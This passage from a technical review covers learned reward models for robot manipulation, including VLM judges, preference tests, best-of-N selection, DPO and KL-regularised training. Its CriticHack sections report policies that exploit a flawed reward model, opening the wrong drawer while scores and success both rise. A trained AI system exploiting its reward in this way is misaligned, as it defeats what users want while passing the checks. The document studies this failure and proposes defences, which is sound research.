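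RRM-Bench-1K tests whether a robot has fulfilled its task, which is narrower than whether it has satisfied a user. The constraint suite covers the right object, destination and order when the task specifies them, but not preferences the user never stated. For example, squeezing a bag and gripping it by the edge both fulfil an instruction to lift it, so an evaluator could score them the same and still get perfect results on the benchmark. A poor result is still informative, because an evaluator that fails to detect that a robot used the wrong basket is unlikely to detect that it used the wrong grip.

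### Newer general models as judges

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current general models judge single actions, such as one reach or one closing of the gripper. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robots directly and had to state the purpose of each action. People labelled 400 of these actions as successful or not and gave a reason for each failure. The models being tested received the same information as the people: the overall task, the stated purpose and images from before and after the action.

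| Judge | Correct on success or failure | Correct on the reason for failure | Correct on both | Cost of judging all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.25% | 80.68% | 71.25% | $26.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.25% | 72.73% | 71.00% | $26.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.50% | 62.12% | 69.75% | $5.00 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, fine-tuned | 76.25% | 74.24% | 67.75% | $0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the stated purpose | 25.25% | 25.00% | 24.50% | $25.18 |

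About 66% of the actions were failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would match the annotators more often than five of the ten other models in the study did. GPT-6 Astra matched them 79% of the time, 13 points better than always answering "failed". Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.52 for Claude Fable 5.2. The annotators later rechecked the actions where GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with them, and accepted its judgment in most cases. Counting those as correct raises its agreement above 90%, but the annotators didn't recheck the cases where they had agreed, so the revision could only raise its score. GPT-6 Astra was also judging actions it had chosen itself, and may overlook the same things in both roles.

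The bottom row of the table matters most for learning preferences. Without the stated purpose, GPT-6 Astra labelled most actions as impossible to verify. A judge evidently needs to know what an action was meant to achieve, so asking whether the gripper closed on the bag's edge makes more sense than asking whether the attempt was good. The study didn't test whether this holds for user preferences.

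The fine-tuned model is an inexpensive judge, costing about a fifth of a cent per action. Du and colleagues trained it on 12,844 actions labelled by GPT-6 Astra, which raised its accuracy on both questions together from 34.75% to 67.75%. Because it learned GPT-6 Astra's standard, someone with a different standard would have to supply new labels.

### A test for one user's preferences

None of these benchmarks measures whether a reward model has learned what a particular user wants. Measuring that requires a small test in which the user judges new rollouts from the robot that will do the job. The user should judge the videos before seeing any scores, and should judge some pairs twice, because inconsistency in the user's judgments limits how often a model can be expected to agree with them.

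The first part uses pairs in which both rollouts succeed. A progress score can rank a success above a failure, so pairs with one of each would overstate how well a model judges the way the robot did the task. Forty pairs are enough for a rough estimate. If the model gets 32 right, its true accuracy is probably between 65% and 90%. The engineer should compare the model's accuracy with that of a progress reward and of a ranking by rollout length alone, using the same pairs. If either does as well, the user's comparisons have added little that this test can detect.

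In the second part, the rollouts differ in one respect that the user values. The engineer can script the robot or guide it by hand, keeping the bag, camera and starting position the same. Speed needs particular care, because a careful grip often takes longer. For a user who cares about the grip and not the speed, useful pairs include:

| Pair | User's answer | Score based on speed | Score based on grip |
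|---|---|---|---|
| Edge grip against squeeze, same speed | Edge grip | Tie | Edge grip |
| Slow edge grip against fast squeeze | Edge grip | Squeeze | Edge grip |
| Fast edge grip against slow squeeze | Edge grip | Edge grip | Edge grip |
| Fast edge grip against slow edge grip | No preference | Fast one | Tie |

The third pair can't distinguish the two scores, so a model that has learned only speed would pass a test made up of such pairs. Real scores are rarely equal, so the score difference for the last pair only needs to be much smaller than the score difference between the two grips.

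The third part counts over-rewarded cases, which requires defining a high score. The false-credit measure from RRM-Bench-1K is easy to adapt for this. The engineer takes the median score of the rollouts the user accepts, then counts how many rejected rollouts reach it. About half the accepted rollouts reach the median by definition, so if about half the squeezes do too, the model probably can't distinguish the two grips.

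Rejected rollouts that reach the median should be counted separately for each reason the user gives for rejecting them. Suppose the user rejects 25 rollouts because the robot misses the bag, 7 because it drops the bag, and 8 because it squeezes the bag. If none of the misses, 1 of the drops and 6 of the squeezes reach the median, the overall rate of 7 in 40, or about 18%, may seem tolerable even though the rate for squeezes is 75%.

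Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found this pattern in a real reward model. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and sometimes opened the upper one. They measured how often Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which was 85% of the time. Against failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, it was only 54%. Those made up about 17% of the failures, and Robometer handled the rest well:

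0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Luo and colleagues also propose a warning sign to check before training. The engineer records rollouts of the current policy and compares the average score of the unwanted behaviour with the average score of the rollouts it could replace. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher, training will probably make it more common. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other outcome. It averaged 0.61, against 0.32 for all rollouts, which is a clear warning even though successes scored slightly higher, at 0.64. If a robot already lifts the chip bag every time, a squeeze can only replace an edge grip, so the engineer should compare the average scores of squeezes and edge grips.

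Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 rollouts for this check. A smaller test can reveal a serious fault but can't rule one out. Even if none of 30 squeezes reaches the median score of the accepted rollouts, the true share of squeezes that do could still be as high as about 10%.

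## Training and steering robots with the learned reward

A robot trained or steered by a reward model's scores will do more of whatever the model overrates. How much more depends on how the engineer uses the scores.

| Use | What happens | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | The engineer discards low-scoring recordings and trains a policy to imitate the rest | Which recordings fall below the cut-off |
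| Choosing among sampled actions | The policy proposes several actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest score | The top of the ranking |
| Direct preference optimisation | The scores rank pairs of the policy's own action plans, and training makes the better plan in each pair more probable | The order within each pair |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy practises, and training raises its expected return | The order and size of rewards, including for behaviour that nobody has recorded yet |

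Reward-conditioned policies and CLIFT's marking of better stretches of behaviour are closest to filtering, because the policy still learns by imitating recordings.

### Why a good filter can be a bad guide

Suppose a robot squeezes the chip bag in 10% of its rollouts and holds it by the edge in the rest. Suppose also that the reward model wrongly scores every squeeze above every edge grip but ranks all other pairs correctly. A random pair contains one squeeze and one edge grip 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the model's preference-ordering accuracy is 82%. That is higher than any of the three models in the RoboArena test achieved on pick-and-place tasks.

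If the robot could sample N rollouts and pick the highest-scoring one, it would avoid a squeeze only if all N were edge grips, so the chance of a squeeze is 1 − 0.9ᴺ.

| Use of the scores | Share of squeezes |
|---|---|
| Pick a rollout at random | 10% |
| Discard the lowest-scoring fifth of the recordings | 12.5% |
| Discard the lowest-scoring half | 20% |
| Pick the best of 4 | 34% |
| Pick the best of 16 | 81% |
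| Pick the best of 64 | 99.9% |

If the reward model wrongly prefers squeezes to edge grips, a light filter does little harm, but picking the best of 16 rollouts usually selects a squeeze. Reinforcement learning can go further, since the policy with the highest return would always squeeze. If the model instead correctly scored every squeeze below every edge grip, picking the better of two rollouts would cut squeezes from 10% to 1%.

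A reward model can have high accuracy averaged over all pairs of rollouts and still select bad ones, because selection depends on the few rollouts with the highest scores. Luo and colleagues scored a larger set of 20,992 rollouts from their drawer task. Robometer ranked a randomly chosen successful rollout above a randomly chosen failed one 81% of the time, but the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest.

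### Choosing among predicted outcomes

A real robot has to predict what each action would do, because it can't try several grips on the same bag and keep the best. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang et al., 2026) combines a video model, which makes the predictions, with a VLM critic, which compares them. At each decision, the policy samples 100 short action sequences, and the program keeps five that differ widely. The video model generates what the camera would see after each of the five. The critic compares the final images in all ten pairs, and the robot carries out the sequence that wins most often.

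The critic learns progress. Its training pairs come from two recipes:

- Of two frames from the same successful rollout, the later one is better.
- Of two frames from the same moment in a success and a failure with the same starting arrangement, the one from the success is better.

In simulated kitchen tasks, this critic chose the better frame 93.6% of the time, while Gemini 3 without such training managed 54.7%.

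On a real arm, with 50 attempts per task, successes rose from 23 to 32 at stacking a cup on a block, from 11 to 16 at picking up a Lego brick, and from 6 to 8 at putting the brick in a bowl. None of these gains is clearly beyond chance on its own, but all three tasks improved. Liang and colleagues warn that gains from picking the best of several actions can come from the sampling alone. That seems unlikely here, because a critic trained only on successes used the same sampling and succeeded 12 and 6 times on the two Lego tasks, about the same as the policy without a critic.

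In simulation, average success over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. Twelve tasks improved and five got worse, including four of the five pick-and-place tasks. Success at moving an object from the sink to the counter fell from 88.8% to 75.7%. The simulator rendered the outcomes in these tests, so faulty video predictions can't explain the losses. The critic may have picked actions that looked like progress but left the robot badly placed for its next move.

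The method is also slow. Generating and comparing five videos takes about 26 seconds on eight A100 processors, for 16 actions' worth of movement.

An engineer could train such a critic on a user's comparisons instead. It would still receive only the last predicted image, so it could score a grip but not the route to it. The policy must also generate the preferred behaviour. If 5% of its samples are edge grips, five random samples include at least one 23% of the time. Drawing 100 samples and keeping a varied five should help, since 100 samples almost always include an edge grip.

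### Peeling to an expert's standard

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, trained a reward model on preferences for how a robot arm peels cucumbers, apples and potatoes with a kitchen knife. The user wants thin, even, continuous peel. One expert gave feedback as ratings rather than comparisons, putting each half-second of peeling into one of six thickness categories, then rating the whole peel for smoothness, continuity and defects. A weighted sum of the two ratings gave the reward for each time step.

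The reward model receives the robot's action and the policy's encoding of two camera images and force-sensor readings. The force readings may supply information about contact that video lacks. On held-out recordings, the model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the expert's labels and ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly.

To use this reward, Lin and colleagues froze the original policy and trained a small network to add corrections to its actions. The network imitates the difference between the recorded action and the action the policy would have taken, and high-reward moments count for more. The weight of a moment with reward r is

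w = exp(βr) / average of exp(βr)

where β sets how strongly the reward matters. A second term in the loss keeps the corrections small. The researchers also tried other ways of using the same reward model, with five attempts for each method and vegetable or fruit.

| Method | Apple: successes, average rating | Potato: successes, average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3 of 5, 3.8 | 4 of 5, 5.9 |
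| Weighted imitation, small corrections | 5 of 5, 7.1 | 5 of 5, 7.3 |
| Weighted imitation, whole policy adjusted | 0 of 5, 1.2 | 2 of 5, 3.0 |
| Imitating only the highest-reward moments | 0 of 5, 1.0 | 4 of 5, 5.2 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 0 of 5, 0.2 | 0 of 5, 2.6 |

An increase from three successes to five could easily be luck, though the higher ratings suggest a real improvement. The difference between five successes and none is much harder to attribute to chance. The apple policies all used the same reward model, with the same accuracy, yet they ranged from complete success to complete failure.

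The filter's failure on apples is surprising, because filtering should be the least demanding use of a reward. But this filter discarded individual moments rather than whole recordings. With only 50 to 200 recordings, it may have removed examples the policy needed to keep the knife in contact with the apple, even if its scores were accurate.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on ranked pairs without reinforcement learning. As Tian and colleagues apply it to robots, each example has a camera observation o and two action plans sampled from the starting policy, π_ref. The preferred plan is a⁺ and the other is a⁻. Training adjusts the new policy, π, to minimise

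loss = −log σ( α [ log(π(a⁺|o) / π_ref(a⁺|o)) − log(π(a⁻|o) / π_ref(a⁻|o)) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). (The formula printed in their paper divides π(a⁺|o) by the starting probability of a⁻, which must be a misprint.)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with α log(π/π_ref) in place of the return. To see why, suppose we want a policy that earns a high reward r without moving far from the starting policy. We can maximise the expected reward minus α times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. The solution is

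π(a|o) ∝ π_ref(a|o) × exp(r(a, o)/α)

Solving for r gives α log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for both plans, so it cancels when we subtract one plan's reward from the other's. DPO can therefore fit the policy to the rankings directly.

At the start, π equals π_ref, so the probability of the preferred answer is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred plan, an edge grip, and halves that of the rejected plan, a squeeze. With α = 1, the probability of the preferred answer rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With α = 0.1, the same change raises the probability to only 0.53. To reach 0.8, the ratio of the two plans' probabilities would have to change by a factor of about a million (4¹⁰). A small α therefore pushes the policy much further from where it started.

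DPO doesn't need a separate reward model if the user ranks enough pairs of plans. RAPL's hardware experiments used one only to produce extra rankings. The plans all come from the starting policy, so the reward model only has to rank familiar behaviour. But if it ranks every squeeze above every edge grip, the policy learns to squeeze from each pair that contains both.

### Success and the wrong behaviour can rise together

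Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same solution, with whole rollouts in place of action plans. If the penalty is strong, this solution implies that a behaviour becomes more common when its average reward is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace, even if successful rollouts score higher still. CriticHack's check before training is based on this rule.

The drawer task shows how this works. The shares and scores below come from Luo and colleagues, except the score for other failures, which is calculated from the overall average. To simplify the arithmetic, every rollout gets the average score for its type, and the penalty's weight is 0.5.

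| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | Share × exp(score / 0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened, task failed | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 47% |

Both the success and the wrong-drawer failure become more common, because both replace failures with very low scores.

The CriticHack experiments tested this by training policies against frozen reward models while the simulator recorded which drawer actually opened. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Luo and colleagues then tested each policy from the same 512 starting conditions. They did five training runs each for Robometer and the simulator's own measure of completion, and three for each of the other rewards.

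| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

The reward and the success rate both rose under Robometer, so an engineer who watched only those might have continued training. The policy, task and training method were the same as with the simulator's reward, so the difference in results must come from Robometer.

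The effect carried over to a real robot. In 120 attempts per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer and failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% for the starting policy to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

Stronger optimisation can also lower the success rate. In a simpler setup, training only chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed the policy, and it settled on those with the highest scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more obvious failure, in which a policy trained only on a general VLM's rewards earned ever higher predicted rewards but never completed its task.

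Opening the wrong drawer is only an analogy for using an unwanted grip, because it means the robot failed the instruction. Lifting the bag by squeezing it counts as a success, so the success rate would be even less informative about the grip.

### Accurate comparisons without a better policy

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare ways of training a progress model and use each model to train policies. One model learned from elapsed time in successful rollouts and from "preferences" between whole rollouts, which always favoured a success over a failure. Another learned from elapsed time and from relations between moments in the same rollout. For example, if a cup slips and the robot picks it up again, progress should be lower right after the slip than before it or after the recovery.

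The relation loss penalises a model that breaks this rule. For a moment t during the setback, it is

max(p(t) − min(p before, p after) + m, 0)²

where p is predicted progress and m is a margin, usually 0.1. If the scores before and after are 0.50 and 0.55, and the score during the slip is 0.48, the loss is (0.48 − 0.50 + 0.1)² = 0.0064. Training then lowers the score during the slip, without anyone having to say how much progress the robot lost.

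The researchers trained policies on four simulated household tasks, with five runs per task. The second column below shows how often the model gave moments after a lasting setback a lower score than the moment before the setback. The third column shows the policies' average success throughout training.

| What the progress model learned from | Setbacks scored correctly | Average success | Final success |
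|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 41.6% | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and preferences | 48.6% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Relations | 58.9% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Elapsed time and relations | 54.5% | 36.7% | 74.7% |

The model trained with preferences identified the successful rollout in 95.0% of held-out pairs and in 98.3% of pairs from the four tasks used for policy training. However, the policies trained with its rewards were no better than those trained with elapsed time alone.

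The model has separate outputs for preference and progress, and the policies received only the progress output. The 95% pairwise accuracy therefore describes an output that the policies never used, so the experiment doesn't show that pairwise accuracy is unimportant. Training the model to compare whole rollouts hardly improved its scoring of individual moments. Engineers should measure the accuracy of the output that the robot will maximise. The "preferences" were also only about success, so the result doesn't show whether a user's preferences about grip or route would help.

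Correct order isn't enough for reinforcement learning either. The model trained on relations alone scored setbacks correctly most often but produced the worst policies. All its scores lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so a large setback hardly changed the reward.

Event2Reward's formula also limits what a preference could do. At each step, the policy receives

r(t) = task reward + γp(t + 1) − p(t)

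where γ is the discount factor. The change in p is the harmless kind of addition that Skalse and colleagues describe: in principle, it can speed up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. That is a useful property when p measures progress and may be wrong. But if the task reward is the same for both grips, putting a preference for the edge grip into p wouldn't make the edge grip the better choice. The preference has to be part of the task reward.

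### Fresh comparisons on new rollouts

As a policy changes, it produces behaviour that the original comparisons never covered. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that reward models trained only on early comparisons could lead to strange behaviour, such as a Pong agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better.

Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise success in the drawer task from 384 labelled robot rollouts. Of these, 288 came from earlier rounds of policy development, including some from policies already optimised against a learned reward. The starting policy was different from the one in the table of rewards above. Training it on Robometer's score alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Training it on Robometer's score multiplied by the classifier's score raised success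 by 15.5 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same (−0.6).

The labels came from the simulator, and there was no comparison with a classifier trained only on old rollouts, so the improvement could come from accurate labels rather than fresh ones. Still, it makes sense to pause training from time to time and show the user new pairs. These should include the highest-scoring rollouts, because behaviour that the model scores too highly will be concentrated among them.

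### Limits on departure from the starting policy

A KL penalty, small corrections or a small number of samples can keep a policy close to its starting point. For instance, picking the best of N samples can't make any behaviour more than N times as common. If a robot squeezes the bag in one rollout out of 1,000, picking the best of 16 raises this to at most about 1.6%, even if the reward always favours squeezing. The limit protects much less if the robot already squeezes the bag 10% of the time.

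The peeling experiment supports making only small corrections to the policy, since adjusting the whole policy with the same reward ruined it. The result mainly shows that limiting the corrections preserved the robot's existing skill, not that a limit can correct a bad reward.

CriticHack suggests that limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point can't make up for a faulty reward. In the runs where success eventually rose by 8.4 points, wrong-drawer failures were up 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40, as the policy moved steadily further from its starting point. Stopping earlier would have meant fewer wrong drawers, but also less success. Policies trained with the added classifier moved slightly further from the start without opening the wrong drawer more often. A limit gives engineers time to notice a fault in the reward, but they still have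 to fix it.

### Separate checks of what the user values

In the drawer task, the simulator's record of which drawer opened revealed wrong-drawer openings that the reward and success rate did not show. For the chip bag, someone could count squeezes in rollouts from before and after training, without looking at the scores. The count should include successful rollouts, because some robots that succeeded in the drawer task had also opened the wrong drawer, and the failure rate did not include them.

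There is also good evidence for checking the average scores of unwanted behaviour before training. In nine studies of drawers and stacked cubes, this check correctly predicted whether training would make wrong-object failures more common. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of the cubes, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it fell to zero.

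When a check reveals a problem, engineers can sometimes change the images given to the reward model. Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each attempt, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the images again for Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all rollouts, and training produced no more of these failures than training on the simulator's own measure did. On the real robot, policies trained this way failed by opening the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful robots also nudged the other drawers.

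Putting objects back works only for unwanted changes to the scene. It wouldn't help when the robot squeezes the bag, because the bag is the object it is supposed to move. For the espresso machine, a distance rule separate from the reward can reject any action whose predicted path comes too close, however high its score. For a careful grip, the user has to keep watching some of the robot's new attempts.
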